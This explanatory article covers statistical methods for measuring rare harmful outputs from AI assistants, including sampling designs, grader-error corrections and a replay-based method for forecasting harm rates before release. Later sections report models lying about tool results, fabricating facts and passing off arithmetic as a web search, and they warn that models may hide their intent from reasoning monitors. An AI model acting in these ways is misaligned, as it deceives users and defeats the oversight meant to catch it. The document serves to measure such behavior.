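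How much clustering matters depends on how the developer draws the sample. If it draws 200,000 individual messages from the billion in the invented log, only about 80 pairs will come from the same conversation, so the binomial standard error is right for that week, however unevenly harm is spread among users. Clustering is a serious problem when the developer draws whole conversations or users and labels everything they contain. Developers may be tempted to do this because a grader often has to read the conversation anyway.

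Suppose 100 persistent users receive all 1,000 of the week's harmful answers to adversarial messages. A sample of 200,000 individual messages has an 18% chance of including at least one of those answers. The developer could instead draw 10,000 of the 50 million users and label about 20 messages from each. That takes the same number of labels but has only a 2% chance of including any of the 100 users. If one of them is included, the sample gains about ten harmful outputs, which raises the estimated rate by 50 per million.

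A common remedy is the bootstrap. Schessl repeatedly draws whole conversations from the sample, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. This fails when the sample contains no harmful output, because every redrawn sample will contain none either. Kaur also warns against using the reduced sample size in the exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. The alternative is a model that lets the rate vary between clusters, such as the beta-binomial. A cruder but safe option is to count clusters. If 40,000 conversations of five messages each contain no harm, the rule of three bounds the share of conversations with any harm at 75 per million, and the rate per message can't exceed that share.

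Clustering also limits how well one week's rate predicts the next week's. If 100 people account for nearly half of all harmful outputs, the rate could fall sharply because a few of them lose interest. An interval calculated from this week's log does not cover that possibility.

### Drawing risky messages more often

Under uniform sampling, almost all the labels go to harmless conversations, such as requests for recipes and emails. Williams and colleagues suggest that future studies sample more heavily from conversations where misbehavior is more likely, then correct for the skew. This is importance sampling applied to logged messages that the model has already answered. A related technique changes how the model generates its answers.

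Let the log contain N messages, and let yⱼ be 1 if the answer to message j is harmful and 0 if it is not. The harm rate is the sum of all the yⱼ divided by N. The developer makes n draws, and each draw selects message j with a probability pⱼ that the developer chooses. (This is a probability of selection and has nothing to do with the elicitation probability p(x).) The estimate divides each label by the probability of drawing it:

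estimated rate = (1/n) · Σ yⱼ / (N · pⱼ), summed over the messages drawn.

To see why this works, consider the average result of a single draw. Message j comes up with probability pⱼ and then contributes yⱼ / (N · pⱼ), so the average is

Σ pⱼ · yⱼ / (N · pⱼ) = (1/N) · Σ yⱼ, summed over the whole log.

The pⱼ cancel, leaving the harm rate. A selected message that was ten times as likely to be selected as under uniform sampling counts one tenth as much. The estimate is right on average even if the selection probabilities come from a poor or biased classifier, provided the developer knows those probabilities exactly and every harmful output has some chance of selection.

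The choice of pⱼ does affect the variance, which is

(1/n) · [Σ yⱼ / (N² · pⱼ) − r²].

A harmful output with a very small pⱼ can make the first term very large. If the developer has only a score qⱼ for the probability that output j is harmful, the variance is lowest when pⱼ is proportional to √qⱼ. Under this rule, an output 10,000 times as likely to be harmful should be only 100 times as likely to enter the sample. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) uses the same rule to decide which database records a more reliable model should check.

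### Dividing 200,000 labels among three kinds of message

The simplest version of the method divides the log into groups, or strata, and draws a chosen number of messages uniformly from each. Suppose a classifier can sort the invented assistant's messages into ordinary, sensitive and adversarial. The harm rate is again Σ wₖ · rₖ, with each rₖ now estimated from the sampled messages. The squared standard error is

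Σ wₖ² · rₖ(1 − rₖ) / nₖ,

where nₖ is the number of labels spent on kind k.

The best way to divide labels among groups of messages is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to 1934. It makes the number of labels in each group, nₖ, proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation within it. For a rare harm, that standard deviation is about √rₖ, where rₖ is the group's harm rate. Ordinary messages have a thousandth of the harm rate of sensitive ones, so their standard deviation is about 1/32 as large. But there are 100 times as many of them, so the rule gives them about three times as many labels. A developer looking for harm might instead put nearly all the labels on risky messages, for example 10,000 on ordinary messages, 90,000 on sensitive ones and 100,000 on adversarial ones.

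| | Uniform sample | Risk-heavy split | Optimal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on ordinary messages | 198,000 | 10,000 | 148,000 |
| Labels on sensitive messages | 1,980 | 90,000 | 47,000 |
| Labels on adversarial messages | 20 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful outputs found, on average | 0.4 | 1,009 | 55 |
| Standard error, per million | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.94 |

The risk-heavy split finds more than 1,000 harmful outputs but is hardly more precise than the uniform sample. It labels every adversarial message that week, far more than it needs, while each ordinary message it samples represents 99,000 others. A single harmful output among the sampled ordinary messages would add 99 per million to the estimate. This would happen in only about one week in a thousand, but it accounts for 99% of the estimate's variance. The optimal split cuts the standard error by more than two-thirds with the same number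 of labels. A uniform sample would need about 2.3 million labels to match it.

With the optimal split, a developer would usually underestimate the standard error. In 98.5% of weeks, the sample would contain no harmful output among the ordinary messages. The developer would then typically estimate a rate of about 2.0 per million, all of it from sensitive and adversarial messages, and calculate a standard error of about 0.5 from the labels, roughly half the true standard error. Finding no harm in 148,000 ordinary messages would only show that the rate for ordinary messages is below about 20 per million. With the risk-heavy split, that bound would be 300 per million.

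Publishing "2.0 per million, plus or minus 1" would therefore be misleading. A fair statement would give the estimate for the risky kinds of traffic and a separate upper bound for ordinary traffic. Weighting the sample makes the known risks much easier to measure, but it can't show that ordinary traffic, which makes up the bulk of the total, is safe. Bounding the ordinary rate at 1 per million would take 3 million labels from ordinary traffic with no harm found.

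Neyman's rule also requires the rates that the developer is trying to measure. A pilot study would probably find no harm among ordinary messages, which make up 99% of traffic. If the developer therefore set their standard deviation to zero, the formula would assign them no more labels. The algorithm in *TS-Neyman* avoids this by drawing a plausible value for each group's variation, given the labels so far, and allocating the next labels as if those values were correct. Groups whose variation is still uncertain keep receiving labels.

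Mistakes by the classifier that sorts the messages don't bias the estimate, because its output defines the groups. But if it puts a tenth of the adversarial messages in the ordinary group, that group's harm rate doubles, and the standard error under the same split rises from 0.94 to about 1.25 per million.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Real traffic does not come in three neat kinds, so a large system usually works with a continuous risk score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes how Pinterest has done this every day for more than a year. The population is every item that received at least one view that day. Each item gets a sampling weight:

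weight = views^ν · (score^γ + ε).

The score comes from the models that Pinterest already uses to detect violating content. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and the score affect selection, and ε is a small constant that gives every item some chance of being chosen. In production both exponents are 1, so doubling an item's views or its score roughly doubles its chance of selection. Items without a score, which are often new, get a substitute such as the day's median score.

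To draw the sample, the software gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −log(U)/weight and keeps the items with the smallest results. This takes one pass through the data, without holding tens of millions of items in memory. A language model that can also read images then labels the sampled items against the written policy. The risk score affects only which items enter the sample, not their labels.

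Pinterest calculates prevalence with a ratio estimator:

prevalence = Σ (Cᵢ · yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ),

where Cᵢ is the number of views of sampled item i, yᵢ is its label and pᵢ is its probability of selection. Apart from a common factor, the top estimates the views of violating content and the bottom estimates all views. Pinterest also stores each sampled item's views by country, part of the app and age of the content, so one daily sample yields a rate for each of these segments.

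In three policy areas, including the score in the sampling weights yielded 6 to 11 times as many violating items as weighting by views alone, with the same number of labels. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, a companion paper by Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), shows why. Weighting by views alone put about 80% of Pinterest's sample in the lowest tenth of the score range, while multiplying views by the score put at least 7% in every tenth.

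More violating items do not always mean a better estimate, as the risk-heavy split shows. To detect the problem, Pinterest monitors the effective sample size, for which it uses a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ², with aᵢ = Cᵢ / pᵢ.

The effective sample size equals the number of labels if all the aᵢ are equal and approaches 1 if one item dominates. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15% but reduced the effective sample size to 8% of the labels. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample was violating content, but the effective sample size was about 1% of the labels and the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Pinterest therefore recommends the smallest γ that finds enough violating items.

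Kish's formula for effective sample size uses only the weights, not the labels, so it measures precision for a quantity unrelated to the risk score. For the invented assistant, it gives 151,000 for the optimal split and 200,000 for a uniform sample, even though the optimal split measures the harm rate as precisely as 2.3 million uniform labels would. A very low value is a useful warning, but the formula should not be used to choose between two designs.

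Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three example policies and publishes the results internally with 95% intervals. It compares seven-day averages and alerts staff when the change exceeds the smallest the sample can reliably detect, which is 5% to 6.5% of the usual rate for these policies. Staff then relabel the same items and send those that most affect the estimate to policy experts, since a single widely viewed item can move the day's figure.

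This sensitivity would not carry over to a much rarer harm. Detecting a 5% change with 10,000 labels a day requires several hundred violating items in each daily sample. Pinterest keeps its rates confidential, but the content it measures this way must be far more common than the invented assistant's harmful outputs. If the assistant's developer labeled 200,000 messages every day using the optimal split, the smallest weekly change it could detect, by Pinterest's formula, would be about two-thirds of the rate of harmful outputs.

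A chatbot developer could use the same design but leave out the views, so that only the score determines the weight. The score should be based on both the prompt and the answer, because most answers to risky prompts are refusals.

### When the risk score misses a kind of harm

A risk score reflects the harms its designers knew about. Suppose the invented assistant develops a new failure that produces 1,000 harmful outputs a week in conversations the classifier scores as ordinary. The true harm rate would rise from 2.1 to 3.1 per million. With the optimal split, a week's sample has an 86% chance of containing none of the new outputs, so the developer would usually keep reporting about 2.0 per million. In other weeks the estimate would jump by at least 6.7 per million, and the developer might dismiss the jump as noise.

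The method is still unbiased because its estimates would average out to the true rate over many weeks, but that is little help to someone reading one week's figure. The risk-heavy split would be worse, with a 99% chance of missing the new harm in any given week. Even a uniform sample would miss it 82% of the time.

Pinterest simulated what happens as its score becomes less accurate. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, while the interval widened by up to 63%. This is reassuring about gradual decline, but the simulation weakened the score for all violating content alike, and violating items still tended to score higher than others. It did not include a category that the score fails to recognize at all. The constant ε offers limited protection in that case, because the value used in the simulation, one millionth, keeps the formula valid but is far too small to bring many low-scoring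 items into the sample.

The effective sample size may give no warning either. In an experiment in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026), a sampler covered one of eight regions of its target and missed 87% of the total probability. The effective sample size was still at least 98% of its maximum, because the calculation included only the points drawn and their weights were nearly equal. For this reason, *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) treats a low value as a sign of trouble but does not treat a high value as a sign of success. In a milder example from Pinterest's test, the effective sample size stayed roughly flat as the score deteriorated, and only the falling number of violating items revealed the loss of precision.

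A practical safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the sample uniformly, regardless of score. *Streaming Model Cascades* calls this defensive mixing and uses it because a score that rates a whole group of positives too low would otherwise keep them out of the sample. If half the draws are uniform, each message has at least half the chance of selection it would have in a uniform sample of the same size, so it counts at most twice as much in the estimate. The standard error is therefore at most about 1.4 times that of the uniform sample, however bad the score is.

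If the developer of the invented assistant replaced half of the risk-heavy sample with uniform draws, the standard error before the new failure would fall from 3.1 to about 1.1 per million, and the weekly chance of catching the new harm would rise from 1% to 10%. The same change to the optimal split would raise its standard error only from 0.94 to 1.0 per million, but it would add little protection because that split already samples ordinary messages at three-quarters of the uniform rate.

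Reweighting cannot account for messages that had no chance of being selected. To save computation, Sharma and colleagues first used a small model to discard conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger model rated only the rest. In a validation test, the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The larger model never rated the other tenth or so, so the resulting rates are probably somewhat too low. If the researchers had also sent the larger model a random sample of the discarded conversations and weighted it to represent all of them, they could have estimated how much harm the first step had missed.

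## How much do grading errors distort a small rate?

The estimates so far assume that graders make no mistakes, but both human and model graders miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. When harm is rare, false alarms distort the estimated rate far more than misses do, because there are so many harmless outputs that flagging even a tiny share of them can produce far more false alarms than there are harmful outputs.

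### What an imperfect grader reports

Let r be the true harm rate and f the grader's false positive rate. A share r of all outputs is harmful, and the grader catches part of it, according to its recall. The remaining 1 − r is harmless, and the grader flags a share f of that. Together they give

measured rate = recall · r + f · (1 − r).

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant uses a grader with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. This grader is right about 99.99% of the time. If the true harm rate is 2.1 per million, the grader flags about 102 per million (0.9 × 2.1 correctly and 100 falsely), so 98% of its flags are false.

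| True rate, per million | Measured rate, per million | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 2.1 | 102 | 98% |
| 4.1 | 104 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 9,099 | 1% |

With this grader, a perfectly safe model would have a measured rate of 100 per million, and a model twice as harmful as the hypothetical one would have a measured rate of 104. False alarms and missed cases cancel at a true rate of about 0.1%. The grader overstates lower rates and understates higher ones.

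Pinterest faces the same problem at rates far above the invented assistant's. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeling model has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the measured prevalence is 90% too high, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, and about half of the detections are false. Low recall does less damage, because missing half the violations only halves the measured rate, while false positives can multiply a small rate many times over. Pinterest therefore writes its labeling prompts to minimize false positives while keeping recall above a set level.

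### Subtracting the expected false alarms

Solving the equation for r gives a correction:

r = (measured rate − f) / (recall − f).

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on disease screening, subtracts the expected false alarms and then scales the result up to allow for missed cases. With exact inputs, it recovers the true rate of 2.1 per million, since (101.9 − 100) / 0.9 ≈ 2.1.

The developer, however, has to estimate f. If it believes that f is 99 per million instead of 100, the corrected rate is 3.2. If it overestimates f by 2%, at 102 per million, the corrected rate falls slightly below zero, which is impossible. Errors in recall matter much less. Assuming a recall of 80% instead of 90% would only raise the corrected rate to about 2.4.

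Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the squared standard error as

[M(1 − M)/n + r² · recall(1 − recall)/m₁ + (1 − r)² · f(1 − f)/m₀] / (recall − f)².

Here M is the measured rate among n graded outputs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of known harmful and harmless outputs used to test the grader. With 200,000 graded outputs, the standard error is 25 per million even if the developer knows f and the recall exactly, and the corrected rate would be negative about 44% of the time. Grading more outputs shrinks the first term but not the last. To reduce the standard error to half the true rate, people would have to test the grader on at least 113 million outputs known to be harmless.

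The same problem affected a 2020 study that tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive, and after adjusting for demographics the researchers put the infection rate at 2.5% to 4.2%. In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) pointed out that the test's false positive rate was uncertain. The test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 uninfected people, a result compatible with a false positive rate of 1.5%, so all fifty positives could have been false. Gelman and Carpenter's 95% interval for the infection rate was 0% to 1.8%.

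The same problem occurs with model graders. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether titles suggested by AI recommenders existed in a catalog. For one catalog, the study had only three human-labeled examples of nonexistent titles, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

If a grader does better than chance, its false positive rate can't exceed the measured rate, because the measured rate counts every output it flags, including all the false alarms. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applied this reasoning to mass testing in 79 Slovak counties. Williams and colleagues' grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers for unsafe assistance with self-harm. Apart from sampling error, its false positive rate on that traffic was therefore at most 37 per million, much lower than the invented grader's. This limit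 doesn't show how many of the flagged answers were actually unsafe.

Pinterest normally publishes its internal rates uncorrected, but applies the Rogan–Gladen formula once the false-positive rate, f, reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For the invented assistant, f is 98% of the measured rate, so the correction is badly needed but too imprecise to use.

### Having people check the flags

A better approach is two-stage review, in which a model grades a large sample and people check everything it flags. Suppose the model grades 100 million of the week's billion messages and flags about 10,190 outputs, of which people confirm 188 as harmful. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the confirmed rate is 1.88 per million, with a standard error of 0.14. Dividing 200,000 human labels among ordinary, sensitive and adversarial messages gave a standard error of 0.94 at best, so two-stage review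 is far more precise and needs only about a twentieth as many human labels.

The confirmed rate is still 10% too low because the grader missed 21 harmful outputs. This error is much more tolerable than a fiftyfold overstatement, if the grader's recall really is 90%.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and the flagged outputs are likely to be the hard cases. If people wrongly confirm 1% of the 10,000 false alarms, they add 100 cases to the 188 real ones and inflate the confirmed rate by half. Reviewers may also miss real cases because they see so few, and only one in 54 of the invented assistant's flags is real. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes this "prevalence effect" and recommends adjusting the share of positives among the test items on which workers receive feedback, and asking workers for probabilities. Reviewers should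 also not see the model's verdict. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, and the study acknowledges that this pulls people toward agreement.

A cheaper option is to take a majority vote of several models. If three graders each had a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and made mistakes independently, the majority would wrongly flag only about 3 in 100 million harmless outputs. But real graders tend to make mistakes on the same borderline cases. In one of Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three models had the same false positive rate as the best individual models, although it caught more violations.

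### Looking for what the grader missed

Checking only the flagged outputs reveals nothing about the harmful ones that the grader passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case involving a company's transaction agents, which are AI systems that handle purchases and similar tasks in conversation. In one batch, an automated judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers found 23 defects. The study notes that no correction could have recovered these defects from the judge's output, because rescaling zero flags still gives zero.

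A random audit of unflagged outputs can help detect missed harm, but a small audit finds only gross failures. In the invented example, where the grader misses 0.21 harmful outputs per million, an audit of 10,000 unflagged outputs would almost certainly find none of them. By the rule of three, the developer could then conclude only that the missed harm was below 300 per million. Even if the grader's recall were 10% instead of 90%, so that the confirmed rate implied a true rate of 19 per million, the audit would have only a 16% chance of finding any missed harm.

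The developer is more likely to find harmful outputs that the grader missed by sampling more heavily from those scored just below its threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) similarly uses a judge's confidence to decide which answers people should review, so that no more than a chosen share of the unsafe ones is missed. In its two test sets, people had rated 30% and 21% of the answers unsafe. If only a few outputs per million were harmful, it would be much harder to collect enough missed cases to check such a guarantee. As with other score-based samples, the developer should select part of the audit sample without using the score.

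### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Statisticians have recently developed ways to combine a large set of model labels with a small set that people have also labeled. The best known is prediction-powered inference, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write in effect as

estimate = share flagged in the large set − average of (model label − human label) in the small set.

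The second term measures how much the grader overstates the rate. Subtracting it makes the estimate correct on average, no matter how inaccurate the grader is. The developer doesn't need separate estimates of recall and f. Chen and colleagues proved that this method has smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

It is still a poor choice for the invented assistant. With 200,000 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited model labels, the standard error would be 22 per million, compared with 3.2 per million from the human labels alone. The grader and the people disagree on about 100 outputs per million, so the method has to estimate and subtract a quantity almost fifty times as large as the harm rate.

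A refinement called PPI++ weights the model labels to minimize the variance. In this example the best weight is about 0.02, so the grader's labels barely affect the estimate. The improvement is equivalent to adding about 3,400 human labels to the 200,000. The grader is much more useful for choosing which outputs people should read, which is why two-stage review does so well.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the grader's recall and false positive rate. It restricts the two grader rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible, which adds some bias but reduces variance. When the data were also split by the grader's confidence, the average squared error fell by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. However, a small random sample of the assistant's traffic would contain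 no harmful outputs from which to estimate recall. The method's usual settings would then restrict recall to between 12.5% and 87.5%, assuming equal tails, which excludes the invented grader's true recall of 90%.

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from much more common failures. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), for example, compares several of them on AI agents' conversations, about 52% of which were unsafe. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate that about 200 human labels can produce an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That is useful for comparing test scores, but ten percentage points is 100,000 per million, which is too wide for estimating a small rate.

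### Errors that differ by topic, language and model

A grader's false positive rate depends on the type of message. Suppose the invented grader wrongly flags 91 per million harmless answers to ordinary messages and 1,000 per million to sensitive ones, for an average of 100 per million over the original traffic. If the share of sensitive messages doubles, false alarms add about 9 per million to the measured rate, while real harm adds only 1 per million. A developer that kept using 100 per million for f would attribute almost all of this increase to harm.

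For this reason, Pinterest has people check a random subset of the weighted sample it uses to measure prevalence. The weights that make the prevalence estimate representative also make the estimates of recall and f representative, whereas a set of convenient examples would give error rates only for those examples. Where errors differ between groups, Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group separately, although this leaves fewer human labels for each.

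Even when people review every flag, differences in the grader's recall can distort comparisons. Suppose the assistant is equally harmful in two languages, but the grader catches 90% of the harm in one and 50% in the other. Reviewers would confirm 1.9 harmful outputs per million in the first language and 1.0 in the second, so the assistant would look almost twice as safe in the language where the grader misses more harm.

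A judge's error rates can also depend on which model it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had models judge whether other models had answered exam questions correctly. He measured each judge by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3. Correcting both models' exam scores with one set of human labels could make the better model look worse, with apparent confidence.

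Lee and colleagues show that, when the mix of outputs changes, prediction-powered inference can become biased while the Rogan–Gladen formula stays unbiased, but only if the grader's errors depend solely on whether an output is truly harmful. Fiedler's results show that this condition can fail when a new model replaces an old one, which is when developers most want a comparison.

More human labels don't necessarily help either. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used a model's calibrated toxicity labels to estimate patterns in online conversations. The resulting intervals contained the right value in 21% of simulated audits with 250 human labels, but in 5% with 8,000. The calibration had left systematic errors in place, so the extra labels only narrowed the interval around a wrong value.

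### Disputed definitions and changes of grader

Counting false positives assumes that each answer has a correct label. At Pinterest, most of the labeling model's false positives are borderline material. If the same were true of the invented assistant, its 100 false alarms per million would count as harmful under a slightly stricter rule, and the harm rate for the same answers would be about 102 per million instead of 2.1.

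*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that its failure rates were particularly sensitive to where the line is drawn between a safe answer and a failure to refuse. It recommends having people check extra cases near that line. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) says expert judgment remains the standard for such questions. But agreement among labelers does not prove them right, because they may all have misread the policy in the same way, as Tian, Paine and colleagues point out in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026).

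A change in the grader can easily be mistaken for a change in the model. If an update raised the hypothetical grader's false positive rate from 100 to 120 per million, the measured rate would rise by 20 per million, almost ten times the true harm rate. Rewording the grader's prompt can be enough to change its error rate substantially. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-5 two different prompts for labeling adult content, and its false positive rates differed by 17 percentage points on a test set that deliberately included many difficult cases.

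Pinterest checks its grader against a "golden set" of content labeled by experts. It regularly runs the same model and prompt on an unchanged version of the set, so any shift in the results points to a technical fault. It also tests the grader on newly added items to see whether the grader is failing on new kinds of content. When the policy changes, experts relabel the old items to show how much of a change in the figures comes from the new policy.

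A golden set can reveal large changes in the false-alarm rate, but it is too small to reveal the shift from 100 to 120 per million. Among 5,000 harmless items, the expected number of false alarms would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6. The developer could instead run both graders on the same 100 million saved outputs and have people review the ones where the graders disagree.

OpenAI recalculated some of GPT-5's earlier test results after changing its graders, to make them comparable with later models' results. Williams and colleagues used the same graders for their forecasts and for the later measurements in real use, so a change of grader could not look like a forecasting error. But false alarms that occur in both measurements can make a forecast look better than it is. For a perfectly safe model, the invented grader would report about 100 per million both before and after release, and the forecast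 would seem almost exact.

### When the answer alone is not enough

Even a careful grader can't identify some misbehavior from the answer alone. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users usually don't see all of it. Williams and colleagues count an answer as containing "fabricated facts" if it presents information as true although the model's reasoning indicates that it is not. An honest mistake could produce the same answer, so a grader that sees only the answer might establish that a claim is false, but not that it is fabricated in this sense.

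A grader can see a threat or an insult in the answer itself, but other categories depend on what the model did. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaves as though it had run a search. To detect this, the grader has to compare the answer with the record of browser use. OpenAI gives its graders the model's full reasoning for all such categories of deceptive or otherwise misaligned behavior.

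Grading a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning reveals what the grader needs. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent. The grader's recall would then fall, and the measured rate of deception could drop even if the model deceived users just as often.

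## Can the rate be forecast before a model is released?

Sampling live traffic measures a harm rate only after users have received the harmful outputs, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate beforehand. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which has the new model generate replies in past user conversations and measures how often those replies break the rules. Williams and colleagues tested the method on the GPT-5 series and compared its forecasts with the rates they measured after release.

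### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one it keeps the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message, and removes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
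4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grader prompt for each kind and measures the share of replies that the grader flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

The forecast is the harm-rate formula with its two ingredients taken from different places:

forecast = Σ D_old(x) · p_new(x).

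Here x is a whole conversation prefix, D_old(x) is its share of the old model's traffic, and p_new(x) is the chance that the new model's reply to it is harmful. The rate after release will be Σ D_new(x) · p_new(x), where D_new(x) is the prefix's share of the new model's traffic. The forecast can therefore be wrong if users bring different conversations to the new model, or if the replay doesn't reproduce how the new model behaves in the real product.

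Each replay produces a single reply from the new model, and the old model wrote all the earlier replies in the prefix. If the new model's behavior tends to worsen gradually over a long conversation, the replay can miss it. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but in preliminary experiments this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The sample came from users who share their data. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, file attachments, outside developers' software, OpenAI's own employees and Codex, the company's coding agent.

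### How close the forecasts came

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, and most of the others were kinds of deception or evasion. The table shows the rates for eight of them, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
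| Assistance with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, where a model misstates or invents what its tools returned. The rate of this behavior more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of it. The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, or passing off arithmetic as a web search, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

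OpenAI reports a median forecast error of 1.5× across the GPT-5 releases. If the real rate were 30 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 20 or 45 per 100,000. The forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release.

A high correlation is fairly easy to get, because some categories are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, but using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives 0.87. Both have a median error of about 1.5×. In five categories the simulation was off by more than a factor of two. The old rates were off by that much in seven, though never by much more than a factor of five.

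The simulation was better at predicting whether a misbehavior would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Among the categories that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation's one mistake among these 13 was to predict that GPT-5.2 would produce less sexual content than GPT-5.1, when the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

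Three of the 13 cases concern extremism, and they deserve less weight than the others. Challenging Prompts produced no extremist answers from any of the models, so it predicted no change, and the researchers scored it as wrong each time. The simulation was right each time, but on very little evidence. It forecast that extremism would rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, which in about 200,000 replays amounts to roughly one flagged reply becoming two. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

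The forecast direction of change can be right even when the forecast rate is wrong, because the researchers compared simulated rates for the old and new models, and an error that affects both equally cancels. For harassment, the real rate was 1.7 to 1.9 times the forecast in all three releases, so a developer could correct for the error. For hate and sexual content, the forecasts were too high for one release and too low for another, so a fixed correction would not help.

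Harassment also shows that a forecast can be too low. OpenAI had expected GPT-5.4's rate in real use to be lower than its model-level estimate of 47 per 100,000, but Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4. The two figures may not cover exactly the same traffic.

### The preregistered tests

To avoid choosing flattering comparisons after seeing the data, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance. The first was that deployment simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The second was that deployment simulation would do better than estimates derived from Challenging Prompts, which they made by fitting a line for each category relating earlier models' test results to their real rates.

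They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If a category occurred K times in N replies and the forecast was p, the score was

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower scores are better. For each category they subtracted the rival method's score from the simulation's, then averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The p-value is the share of all possible combinations of signs that would give the simulation an average at least as favorable as the real one.

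The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. These were no longer pre-release forecasts, but the outcomes could not have shaped them directly because nobody on the team looked at the outcome data until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the rival estimates that had favored the simulation.

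| Version of the forecasts | p-value against GPT-5.2's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, with the improved simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrected rival estimates | 0.66 | 0.047 |

No version of the simulation showed a statistically significant advantage over reusing the old rates. Its advantage over Challenging Prompts appeared only after the simulation was changed, and it shrank after the corrections. The researchers say the final result should not count as confirmation. The forecasts OpenAI filed before release did not significantly outperform either method.

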